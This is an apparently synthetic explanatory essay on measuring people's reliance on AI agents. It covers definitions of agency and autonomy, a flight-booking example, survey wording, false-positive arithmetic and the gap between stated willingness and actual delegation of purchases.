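# Measuring how far people rely on AI agents for consequential actions

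## What has to be measured: action, stakes, checking and repetition

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as sending a message, editing a file or making a payment, as well as produce text. People use agents to write software, sort email, shop and book travel. Relying on an agent means letting an outcome depend on its work without redoing that work or checking it in full. It is hard to find out how much people rely on agents and how much is at stake when they do. User counts are the easiest figures to get, but they give equal weight to a person who once asked an agent to find a restaurant and a bookkeeper whose agent pays forty suppliers every Friday. The restaurant search is trial use, because little depends on the result. The supplier payments are consequential delegation if the bookkeeper no longer reviews them herself.

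Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges this and adopts the definition given above, partly because an analyst can apply it to data by checking whether the system called a tool. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there. Other writers use the word much more narrowly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reproduces a scale on which only a fully autonomous AI counts as an agent, and adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. Two surveys about "agents" may therefore be counting different things.

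The most important distinction for reliance is between advice and action. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from earlier chat systems, which gave people information and recommendations but left the work to them, to agents that do the work on their behalf. Feng and colleagues count fetching information from a website as an action, yet an agent that has read ten airline sites has changed nothing in the world. It is therefore useful to have a narrower term, "consequential action", for an action that is hard to undo or whose failure would damage someone's finances, health, legal standing, reputation or data.

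That definition combines two properties that *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) separates: "criticality", which is how bad the consequences of failure are, and "reversibility", which is how far anyone can undo the effects. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible, while sending the email outside the company or deleting the database is not. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reversibility depends on the tool and on how hard the action is to roll back, whoever authorised it. A bank transfer is as hard to recover when a person approved it as when the agent made it alone, so anyone measuring stakes has to do so separately from approval.

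### Trust, delegation, reliance and oversight

Everyday speech uses these four words almost interchangeably, and some of the confusion in published figures starts there.

Trust is a person's belief that the agent will do well. The standard treatment, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), predates AI agents by two decades and reviews research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. It defines trust more exactly, as an attitude that someone holds when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it, and distinguishes it from reliance, saying "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes their intention to use it, and they act on the intention if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on,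 or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See concluded that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it.

Lee and See's examples show that relying more on automation can help or harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Following earlier work, Lee and See call relying on automation inappropriately "misuse" and rejecting its capabilities "disuse", and they say trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. We cannot tell from the number of people who rely on an agent whether their trust is well calibrated; we also need to know how often the agent gets things wrong.

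Delegating a task to an agent means having it carry out the task and giving it some authority to decide how. Tomašev and colleagues argue that whoever delegates assigns responsibility and authority as well as splitting a job into pieces, so delegation raises the question of who answers for the result. Mittal and colleagues consider the agent's discretion unavoidable, because people give short, loose instructions, such as "fix a piece of code", and the agent has to decide how to plan the work, which steps to take and what to report back.

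Either delegation or reliance can be high while the other is low. Mittal and colleagues open with a Reddit user who supervises most of what a coding agent does because it strays so often, and finds this several times slower than doing the work alone. That person delegates daily but relies on the agent very little. Someone who copies a figure from a chatbot into a tax return without checking it has delegated almost nothing but relied on the answer completely.

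Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, explain why trust and delegation can differ. A person may trust a system but still verify its output because the task is risky or matters to them personally, and may delegate to a system they trust less when they are tired, short of time or lacking expertise. They distinguish intended delegation, which is what people say they would hand over, from enacted delegation, which is what people hand over during a task. Their own experiment measured only intentions, and high trust often went with a choice to verify. To measure enacted delegation, they propose recording how much of each task the person transferred and how central that part was, what checking the person did afterwards, and whether the person noticed trouble and took back control. They recommend considering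 these measures together, since handing over a lot and recovering control in time may reflect better oversight than handing over a little and never checking it. Nobody has tested the scheme yet, but it is a reasonable list of what an ideal log would contain.

Oversight is what a person does to check, steer, stop or reverse an agent. For example, a person can set a spending limit before the agent acts, watch and interrupt while it works, or read the receipt and cancel the order afterwards. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires being in a position to step in when it matters, and that approving every action is unnecessary. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this view, but people can still oversee an agent without approving its actions, and a count of approvals would miss that oversight.

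Conversely, a person can approve every step and control very little. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in managers' decisions, uses a distinction from economics between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that draws up the list of options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while the manager keeps formal authority.

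### Levels of automation and autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions of a system designers should automate, and to what extent. They distinguished between acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. A travel agent program might collect and rank every fare without human help, propose one, and leave the purchase to the traveller. Calling this program "70% automated" would hide the fact that the traveller still controls the only step that spends money.

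Feng and colleagues grade agents into levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with one agent and one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. At level 2, as a *collaborator*, the user edits the agent's plan, splits the tasks with it and can take over its work at any moment. The user of a level 3 agent is a *consultant*: the agent plans and carries out the work over a longer stretch, and comes back for preferences and direction. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent contacts only when it hits an obstacle, needs a password or wants a signature for a consequential action. At level 5 an *observer* can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has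 no other means of involvement. (The survey of definitions mentioned earlier includes a scale on which the *AI* is the consultant or the collaborator, so the same word can mark quite different arrangements.)

Feng and colleagues' scale treats autonomy as a design decision by the developers about how far an agent runs without its user. Autonomy is separate from capability, because a very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action. It is also separate from the range of things the agent can do. In their example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy, though it can do very little. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, also distinguishes what an agent can do, which its tools determine, from how independently it does it, which its configuration determines. A list of an agent's tools is therefore poor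 evidence of how much freedom its users give it.

The other is that the levels describe products, and people differ in how they use a product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, assigns them levels on this scale and notes which actions need the user's approval and whether one approval covers all later actions. This is useful, but it does not show whether a given user reads the approval requests. Feng and colleagues recognize the difficulty, and their open problems for level 4 include how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and how an agent can tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. Anthropic makes the general point that the model, the user and the product together produce the autonomy observed in practice.

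### Four questions and a flight

We can know an agent's level of autonomy without knowing whether the ticket it buys costs 40 euros or 4,000, whether the traveller looks at what she approves, or whether she will use the agent again next month. Four questions together separate trial use from consequential delegation: what the agent does, what is at stake, whether the user checks it, and whether she delegates the task repeatedly.

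- **Action:** did the agent act, or did it only advise?
- **Stakes:** was anything at stake in what it did?
- **Checking:** did the person check the work or redo it?
- **Repetition:** does the person keep doing it?

Suppose a woman in Lisbon has to fly to Copenhagen for a job interview, and the cheap fares are non-refundable. She can involve an agent in the booking at any of five levels.

| What the agent does | Action | Stakes | Checking | Repetition |
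|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests flights | No | Low | She chooses and books herself | Unknown |
| Fills in the booking form | Yes | Low | She reads the form, then pays | Unknown |
| Asks before paying | Yes | High | Only if she reads the request | Unknown |
| Pays within a budget | Yes | High | None before payment | Unknown |
| Rebooks without asking | Yes | High | None before payment | Built in |

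When the agent moves from suggesting flights to filling in the form, it starts to act, because it is now operating the airline's website. Very little is at stake, since she can close the page without consequence. But if the form includes her passport number and the site is fake, the site already has her data.

Once the agent can pay after asking her, the stakes rise, because the purchase is hard to reverse and a wrong date could make her lose the fare and possibly the job. It also becomes harder to tell whether she checked the details. Earlier she had to go through the form herself to buy the ticket. Now she only has to tap "approve", and the record of that tap looks the same whether she compared the dates with her invitation or approved the request while crossing the road. Even if she reads the request carefully, she sees only the flight the agent chose, so her approval doesn't correct for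 a better connection it passed over. This is a small example of the gap between formal and real authority.

If a user lets an agent spend up to 300 euros on a flight without her approval, no one checks the purchase before it happens. The spending limit is still a form of oversight, but it only caps the price and doesn't prevent a booking for the wrong date. She may read the confirmation afterwards, but if the airline no longer allows changes by then, she will discover any mistake too late to correct the booking.

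The last degree differs in repetition. A strike cancels her flight at three in the morning, and the agent buys a seat on another one while she sleeps. She has given it standing permission to make decisions that had not yet arisen, including whether a new purchase is necessary. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, she is close to being an observer, but not quite one as long as she can change the budget or send the agent a new instruction.

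Repetition differs from the other measures because it may be present or absent in any of the first four rows. A traveller might ask for suggestions before every trip for ten years and never let an agent use her bank card. A standing permission is also ambiguous, because she may have left it on deliberately or forgotten about it, and it never leads to any action if no flight is cancelled. The stakes can also change while everything else stays the same. If the fare is fully refundable, letting an agent pay without asking might be just a sensible experiment. So people don't necessarily move through the five degrees in order as they go from trial use to reliance. A person can try out the last one on a cheap ticket, or rely heavily on the first by booking whatever tops the agent's list.

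### What a rate is a share of

An indicator is an observable quantity that researchers take as a sign of something they cannot observe directly, in this case reliance. Examples are the number of approvals per session and the share of survey respondents who say they have let an agent buy something. Every indicator rests on an assumption about how it relates to reliance. If approvals fall, people may be relying on the agent more, or they may have moved it to a test environment where mistakes do no harm.

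Another difficulty is choosing what to count. Some logs record tool calls (single requests by an agent to a tool, such as one file edit or one payment). Others record turns (the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop), whole sessions, or accounts. The choice can greatly change the result. In an invented example, 100 people use a travel agent program in one month. Ninety have one session each, get suggestions and buy their own tickets for 200 euros each. The other ten have four sessions each and let the agent pay for a 100-euro ticket every time. Every session involves 20 tool calls, mostly searches and page loads.

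A headline could correctly report any of four rates for how common it is to let the agent pay. Ten percent of people let it pay. It paid in 40 of 130 sessions, or about 31%. Payments made up 40 of its 2,600 tool calls, or 1.5%. It paid 4,000 of the 22,000 euros spent on tickets, or about 18%.

Real data have the same property. Anthropic warns that a sample of tool calls over-represents work that takes many steps, such as software projects with repeated file edits. It still counts tool calls for the agents its customers build, because it cannot reliably group those agents' requests into sessions. Researchers often have to use the unit their records allow, which may not be the one that suits their question.

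Researchers can get such numbers in three ways. They can ask people in surveys and interviews what they have let an agent do, what they would let it do, and how far they trust it. They can run experiments in which participants decide whether to hand something over to an agent, varying the stakes, the agent's error rate or the effort needed to check its work. Or they can study records of ordinary use, such as a company's usage logs and approval settings, or the traces that agents leave in public code, tool downloads and payments. Of the stages in Lee and See's chain, surveys and interviews measure beliefs, attitudes and intentions, along with whatever behaviour people remember accurately. Experiments measure behaviour under conditions the researcher chose. Usage records measure behaviour under the conditions people actually face, but they usually leave out people's reasons and cover only what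 passes through the system that keeps them.

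## Asking consumers whether they use AI agents

The simplest way to find out whether people use AI agents is to ask them. A polling firm puts a question to a sample of people and calculates what percentage of those who answered said yes. Usually the firm also weights the answers, so that if the sample has too few women over 65, for example, the answers of those it does have count for more. The percentage depends on how respondents understood the question, how far back they had to remember, which examples they saw, whom the firm included in the denominator and how people got into the sample.

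Three surveys from 2026 produced very different estimates of how many people use AI agents. SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention, found that 68% of 2,026 US adults use an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). Channel V Media, a New York public relations agency, reported that 8% of US adults currently use "agentic AI". *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) traces that figure to a June survey of 7,675 people by the research firm Prosper Insights & Analytics. The consulting and accounting firm EY found that 16% of 18,152 people in 23 markets had used AI that acts on their behalf, without human intervention, in the past six months (*As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, 2026).

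SEON published its results in November, five months after Prosper's interviews. Agent use did not grow eightfold in that time, so the surveys must have measured different things.

All three sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. SEON's chief executive used the results to argue that businesses need to tell helpful agents from harmful ones, which SEON's product is meant to do. Channel V helps companies influence how AI systems describe them, and EY advises businesses on AI. As Rijo says of Channel V, this does not make the numbers wrong, but it probably affects which numbers go in the headline. Channel V led with the 40% who would hand over a task rather than the 8% who use an agent now.

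### What respondents take "agent" to mean

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Of these, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or something from science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents. This does not measure understanding, since someone can know what an agent is and still think of ChatGPT first. But it suggests that if a pollster asks about "AI agents" without defining the term, many respondents will have to guess what it means, and a chatbot is the obvious guess.

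The noun used in a survey question makes a large difference to the results, even when the same people answer in the same week. When Pew asked people how often they interact with "artificial intelligence", 66% said several times a week or more. When it asked them about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, 49% said they use them at all, and 34% said they use them several times a week or more.

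SEON's 68% looks much more like a count of AI users than of agent users. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found in May that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* puts the share who use any AI for personal purposes at 68%, the same as SEON's figure for agents. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives a lower figure, with 37% of adults using AI for personal activities daily or weekly in November 2025. If SEON's respondents had understood an agent as software that takes actions, their answers would mean that more Americans now use agents every week than used chatbots at all in February. Their other answers also support this reading. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they had requested, and 32% would share no information with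 an agent.

EY's question was narrower because it required that the AI act, but EY's own examples show how broad that description still is. Ten percent of people had used AI agents to buy products, 11% had let AI refill shopping carts and make purchases, 11% had let it manage their finances and carry out banking tasks, and 9% had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi. Riding in a driverless taxi is consequential, but the passenger is relying on a transport company, much as she does on a bus. Respondents could also count a monthly coffee subscription as an automatic refill, or a savings app that rounds up purchases as AI banking, though neither needs an AI agent in the sense of a model that chooses which tools to use.

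Respondents can also underreport their use of agents. Rijo notes that in August ChatGPT became able to book restaurant tables through Yelp within an ordinary conversation. Someone who books a table this way has used an agent but may well tell a pollster that she only uses a chatbot.

Defining the term helps. The survey behind Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026) opened with a note explaining its terms to respondents. Channel V's release does not disclose how its survey defined agents. The 8% result is also uncertain, because Channel V's email to journalists put current use at 7%, and the release gives 7% as the rate among employees.

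| Survey | Subject of the question | Period | Said yes | What a "yes" could include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEON | An AI agent, for a personal task | At least weekly | 68% | Probably any AI product, chatbots included |
| Channel V Media | Agentic AI | Current use | 8% | Whatever the respondent understood by the term |
| EY | AI that acts without human intervention | Past six months | 16% | Purchases, cart refills, banking, driverless taxis |
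| Pew Research Center | An AI chatbot | "Ever use" | 49% | Search, advice, images, entertainment |

Pew's figures are the most transparent of the four because Pew publishes its questions word for word. But they are the least useful for measuring delegation. None of the uses on Pew's list, such as searching for information, getting medical advice or making images, involves letting the chatbot act in the outside world.

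### Task lists, periods and denominators

Forty percent of Channel V's respondents would let an agent take on at least one everyday task. That is a figure about willingness, not past behaviour, but it shows how any "at least one" total arises. The most popular task, booking a restaurant, drew 12%. Buying groceries drew 11%, managing a smart home 10%, teaching the respondent's children 6% and buying a car 5%. If nobody had picked more than one of these, the five together would cover 44% of people. If each choice were independent of the others, the share picking at least one would be

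1 − (0.88 × 0.89 × 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.95) ≈ 37%.

So the total can reach 40% even if no single task is one that many people want to delegate to an agent. The total also depends on the length of the list, because adding a task can raise it but never lower it. As Rijo points out, Channel V does not disclose how many tasks it offered.

Long lists also accumulate mistakes. PYMNTS's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (2026) covers 54 activities in nine areas of daily life. If respondents to a survey with a list of that length had a 2% chance of wrongly ticking each item, and these mistakes were independent, 66% of people who had done none of the activities would appear to have done at least one. Real mistakes cluster in careless respondents, so the error would be smaller, but readers can't judge its size if the pollster reports only the share who ticked at least one item.

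EY's results show slight signs of such clustering. The figures for the four examples add up to 41%, so if the 16% total covers only these four, the people in it reported about two and a half of them on average. They might be enthusiasts who automate whatever they can, or people who tick boxes freely.

The recall period changes the rate even when everyone remembers perfectly. Someone who has an agent book a trip twice a year will usually count as a user if the survey asks about the past six months, but only about one time in 26 if it asks about the past week. A short period therefore mostly captures frequent users, while a long one also captures people who tried an agent once and gave up. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which counts anyone who has tried one, however long ago. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one, which is closer to measuring a current habit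 but still does not separate people who use one twice a day from those who use one twice a year. Asking how many times people used an agent over a stated period distinguishes trial use from reliance better than either wording.

Survey percentages also depend on the group they are taken from. Pew found that 42% of chatbot users get medical advice from chatbots, which is 20% of all adults. A headline that leaves out "chatbot users" would wrongly apply the 42% to all Americans. Channel V reports that 66% of Boomers who use generative AI search with it. Only 32% of Boomers use generative AI, so Rijo calculates that about 21% of all Boomers search with it.

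EY's figure of 16% is an average of 23 markets weighted equally, so Denmark counts for as much as India, and the figure does not describe the population of any one market. In the eight markets that EY calls "Pioneers", 24% of people had used autonomous AI, compared with 13% and 11% in its two other groups. EY's press release for the same survey, *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), lists the Pioneers, and the United States is not among them. A figure of 11 to 13% is therefore probably a fairer comparison with Channel V's 8% than 16% is.

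### Who answers

Pollsters recruit in two main ways. For a probability sample, they choose people at random from a nearly complete list, such as all home addresses, and try to persuade them to take part. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered to answer surveys, often for small payments. Pew's American Trends Panel and NORC's AmeriSpeak are probability panels. Pew interviews some people by telephone, and for years it gave tablets and data plans to panel members who had no internet at home.

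Surveying people online is a bigger problem when the topic is AI, because people who are rarely online are probably less likely to use it. SEON surveyed people online and weighted the results on nine demographic variables. Weighting can correct the share of 70-year-olds in the sample, but those who fill in online surveys still differ from those who have never owned a computer. EY set quotas for age, gender and location, and warns that its results for India, China, Brazil and Japan describe people with internet access, not the general population.

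A pollster who measures AI use among online volunteers may well be sampling people who use it more than most. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed people on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. In Pew's survey, only 44% of US adults used ChatGPT at all. Recruitment may not explain the whole gap, because most of the Prolific sample was British and answered several months later.

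Some respondents are AI agents completing studies on their own. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that these agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. That error is negligible for a question about television, but not for a question about something that only 3% of people do.

### Why rare behaviour is hard to count

Three quantities determine what a survey will report. The true rate is the share of people who have really done the thing, for example let an agent pay for something without asking. Sensitivity is the share of those people who say yes. The false-positive rate is the share of everyone else who also say yes, because they misunderstood the question, misremembered or were clicking through to get paid. The people who say yes are the real users who answer correctly plus the non-users who answer wrongly, so

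measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a firm surveys 2,000 adults, of whom 60 (3%) have let an AI agent pay for something. If 90% of those 60 say yes when asked, the firm counts 54 of them. If 5% of the other 1,940 also say yes, that adds 97 people. The firm then reports a rate of 7.55% (151 of 2,000), about two and a half times the true rate, and about two thirds of the people it counted have never let an agent pay.

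Both error rates in this example would be respectable for an ordinary survey question. But non-users outnumber users by more than thirty to one, so the small share of non-users who wrongly say yes outnumber the users who correctly say yes. If the true rate were 30%, the same error rates would give an estimate of 30.5%, and only about one in nine of the people counted as users would be non-users. Questions that work well for chatbots can therefore fail for agents, which fewer people use.

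The errors also make the answers to follow-up questions unreliable. If the firm asks its 151 "users" whether they check what the agent buys, most of the responses will come from people who have never let an agent buy anything.

The formula can also run backwards, to estimate the true rate from the measured one:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

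If Channel V's question has a sensitivity of 90%, its 8% result would mean true use of 6.8% with a false-positive rate of 2%, 3.5% with a rate of 5%, and 1.2% with a rate of 7%. We can't tell from the 8% alone which of these is right. A larger sample would not help, because sampling error for 7,675 people chosen at random is only about 0.6 of a percentage point, far less than the uncertainty about how many of the yeses are mistakes.

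These errors also distort trends. If true use doubled from 3% to 6% and the error rates stayed the same, the measured rate would rise from 7.55% to 10.1%, an increase of only a third. The error rates may also change. As companies call more products "agents", more people may apply the word to a chatbot they have used for years, which would raise the measured rate even if what people delegate had not changed.

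### What people misjudge and what they hide

False positives push survey rates up, but people may also under-report some of what they delegate to AI. The best evidence of under-reporting comes from comparing their answers with their logs.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people to rank the ways they used chatbots for personal questions. The participants then uploaded their chat histories to a tool that classified each of the 140,834 messages, separating requests for a decision or judgment ("tell me what to do") from requests for help thinking a question through. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use.

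People underreported asking the AI to decide, which was the most common use in the logs but ranked third in their reports. They overreported using it to deliberate, which ranked second in their reports but second to last in the logs. When one of the "tell me" uses was among a person's three most frequent, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other uses. One participant wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

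Some of this gap may come from the labels, because a participant and a classifier can disagree about what counts as asking for a decision. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, though 92% of participants agreed afterwards that the analysis described their use accurately. The sample is small, and the study covers advice rather than delegated actions such as payments. Still, it raises a problem for any survey of reliance, because people seem to notice that they use AI but not how much they let it decide.

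Embarrassment is another possible cause. Sehgal and colleagues tested for it by asking about something respondents had reason to hide, the use of AI to complete paid research studies. They put the question directly to 504 people, and 11% admitted having done it. The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, a technique that lets people answer without revealing themselves. Each person saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true. Some saw three harmless statements, and others saw the same three plus the sensitive one. If the average count were 1.20 for the short list and 1.34 for the long one, the difference would mean that 14% of people had done the sensitive thing, although nobody could say which ones. (Sehgal and colleagues used two such lists per person, with the extra statement on one of them, and averaged the results.)

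The list experiment gave an estimate of 14%, compared with 11% for the direct question. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that people were lying. But a list experiment can only correct for concealment. People who have forgotten what they did will leave it out of an anonymous count too.

Sehgal and colleagues also obtained ChatGPT histories from a separate group of 408 Prolific workers and matched them with the times when those workers were completing studies. In this group, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. All of them used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of the survey sample, so the figure is not directly comparable with the survey. If the weekly users in the survey behaved like the workers who donated their histories, and nobody else in the survey used AI on a study, the true rate in the survey sample would be about 43%, nearly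 four times the 11% who admitted it when asked directly.

The logs have errors too, and these distort an "at least once" figure most. A language model judged which exchanges had helped with a study, and it agreed with a human coder on 88% of 100 test cases. Workers whose ChatGPT use ever overlapped with a study had nearly 40 overlaps on average, and one mistaken label among them could wrongly count a worker as a user. The 43% figure is therefore likely to be too high, though a great many labels would have to be wrong for the correct figure to be 11%.

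Asking people only whether they have ever used AI reveals little about how much they use it. In the same logs, AI assistance appeared in 1% of the 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of it. A worker who used it once in three years would give the same answer as one who used it every week.

There is less evidence on how many people hide AI use in general. YouGov found that 28% of Americans who use AI tools several times a day have hidden their use from a partner or family member, as have 18% of those who use them once a day. People who hide their use from family may still report it to a pollster, however. When Pew asked people who do not use chatbots why they don't, only 3% said fear of being judged was a major reason. Concealment probably matters most where AI use breaks a rule or looks like laziness, which may be true of schoolwork but much less so of buying groceries.

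### Asking about an action

Pew's questions about household devices are a better model than its questions about chatbots, because people can answer them by thinking about a device they own, without needing an opinion about what AI is. Pew first asked whether people had a thermostat at home. It then told the 90% who did that some thermostats use AI to learn heating patterns and adjust the temperature, named a brand as an example, and asked whether theirs was one of these. Thirteen percent of thermostat owners said yes and 4% were not sure.

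A survey about delegation could do the same with an action. For purchases, it might ask:

1. In the past 30 days, have you bought anything online for yourself or your household?
2. Some AI tools only suggest products, and you place the order yourself. Others place the order and submit the payment. In the past 30 days, has an AI tool placed an order for you? (Yes / No, it only made suggestions / No, I did not use one / Not sure)
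3. Think of the most recent order it placed. Which app or tool was it, what did it buy, and roughly how much did it cost?
4. Who gave the final approval for the payment? (I approved this order / I had set a rule or limit earlier, and it paid without asking me / Someone else / Not sure)
5. What did you check before the payment went through: the item, the price, the seller, the delivery date, or none of these? Did you check anything afterwards?
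6. If the order had been wrong, could you have cancelled it or got your money back?
7. How many orders has it placed for you in the past 30 days?

These questions cover the action, the stakes, the checking and the repetition, which a yes to "Do you use AI agents?" can't show. Asking people to name the tool and the purchase is mainly a way to catch mistakes. Someone who answers "ChatGPT, it recommended a vacuum cleaner" has only received advice, so the researcher can exclude that person. A strict rule will also exclude a few real users who can't remember the details, but for rare behaviour the gain in accuracy outweighs that loss. If the rule cut the false-positive rate in the earlier example from 5% to 0.5% and sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the survey would report 2.9% instead of 7.55%, close to the true 3%. False positives would make up about a sixth of the people counted instead of two thirds.

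Answers about checking are the least reliable. Most people know that they ought to read before they approve, and someone who tapped a button three weeks ago may sincerely but wrongly remember having looked at the price. A list experiment could show whether people exaggerate, but it is imprecise for rare behavior. With almost 2,000 respondents, Sehgal and colleagues' estimate of 14% had a margin of more than four percentage points either way, which is larger than the true rate in the example. Asking a subset of respondents to share their order history, as Sehgal and colleagues did with study records, would show whether and how often the orders took place, but not whether anyone read them first.

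Small samples are a problem even when everyone answers honestly. If 3% of adults have let an agent buy something in the past month, a survey as large as Pew's would find about 150 of them. Any percentage estimated from that group, such as the share who checked the price, would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

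## Asking people what they would let an agent do

Few people have let an agent pay for anything, so many pollsters instead ask what people would let an agent do, which everyone can answer. The answers measure stated willingness, which can far exceed use. In Channel V's survey, five times as many people said they would hand over a task as were using an agent. The answers also depend heavily on the situation that the pollster asks people to imagine.

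### How much control people imagine giving up

*Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries, which the consulting firm Accenture ran in January 2026. Seventy-four percent of respondents would tell an agent to carry out specific tasks, such as returning a pair of shoes or renewing a subscription, while they stayed in charge. Thirty-two percent would let it choose what to buy within a budget, but would check its choice before approving payment. Nine percent would let it start and complete purchases without them, within limits they had set.

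About 32% would let an agent choose a purchase, but only 9% would let it buy. This drop matters most for reliance, because a person who lets the agent buy gives up the check before payment. The drop appears in every type of purchase. For recurring services such as insurance and utilities, 36.1% would let the agent choose and 12.5% would let it buy. For travel, the figures are 29.5% and 7.0%.

In the same survey, 74% said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. Someone who would let neither make the purchase could truthfully agree, so this result is very weak evidence that people would delegate purchases to an agent.

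Wright and colleagues also score each stage of shopping, from discovering products to managing returns, by how far people would delegate it. An answer counts 3 if the agent would handle the stage completely, 2 if it would work alone but wait for the person's approval, 1 if they would do it together, and 0 if the person wants no agent. The score is the average answer divided by 3. Payment would score 0.5 if half of the respondents would hand it over completely and half would not involve an agent. It would also score 0.5 if half would wait to approve the agent's work and half would work alongside it, although in that case nobody would let the agent pay unchecked. The published scores all lie between about 0.38 and 0.54, a range that many different mixtures of answers could produce.

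Accenture, which advises companies on selling through agents, concludes that "Consumers are ready. Systems are not." The 74% figure partly supports this if "ready" means willing to give an agent instructions, but 91% of respondents did not say they would let an agent spend money unsupervised.

### The same purchase in different words

Other surveys that explicitly ask about letting an agent act without the person's final say produce figures close to Accenture's 9%. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers in January and found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for cheap things like household supplies, while 31% would let it narrow down the choice of household supplies. The market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australian adults in October which of ten tasks they would let an agent do without checking with them first. *Australians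 wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 7% would let it make a purchase.

Surveys find much more willingness to use agents when they don't specify who makes the final decision. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that YouGov ran with the payment company Visa, 42% said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases on their behalf. But in a follow-up question, 81% of that group said they would not be comfortable with it spending more than $100 without authorisation. The remaining 19% make up 8% of all respondents, about the same share that Accenture, Gartner and Conjointly found.

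The marketing firm RTB House asked American millennials whether they would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget, with and without the right to return them within seven days. According to Retail Dive, 42% would if they could return the goods, and about a third would if they couldn't, a difference of eight or nine percentage points.

The highest figure comes from the marketing agency Croud, which found that 69% of US consumers are open to AI buying for them without explicit approval in at least one category. The figure is high partly because it includes people who are open to this in only one category. Conjointly's survey shows the same effect, since no single task was accepted by more than 25% of respondents, yet only half refused all ten. This way of counting probably does not explain the whole gap between 7% and 69%.

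| Survey | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conjointly | A purchase, without checking first | 7% |
| Accenture | Completing purchases alone, within set limits | 9% |
| Gartner | Making the purchase decision, in the most favourable category | 11% |
| YouGov with Visa | Making purchases on their behalf ("very" or "somewhat" likely) | 42% |
| Croud | Buying without approval, in at least one category | 69% |

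Answers about what people would refuse are also hard to interpret. In December 2025 YouGov asked 1,187 British adults which tasks they would never trust AI with, whatever the circumstances. Seventy-two percent chose acting on their behalf without prior approval for each action, but only 42% chose making travel decisions. At least 30% therefore rejected unapproved action in general without ruling out AI making their travel decisions. They may have pictured an AI that picks a destination and leaves the booking to them, or they may object to the principle more than to any particular case. The other 28% may also be unwilling to let AI act without approval, since they were asked only what they would never trust it with.

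### What a free yes is worth

Economists have studied hypothetical choices for decades, because governments want to know what people would pay for things that have no market price, such as a clean lake. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. To measure it, researchers ask one group what they would pay for an item, sell the item to another group by the same procedure, and compare the amounts.

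*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons of stated and real values from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to real value was 1.35, though some ratios were far higher. At the median ratio, for example, people who said they would pay $13.50 actually paid $10. A later analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, found that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two.

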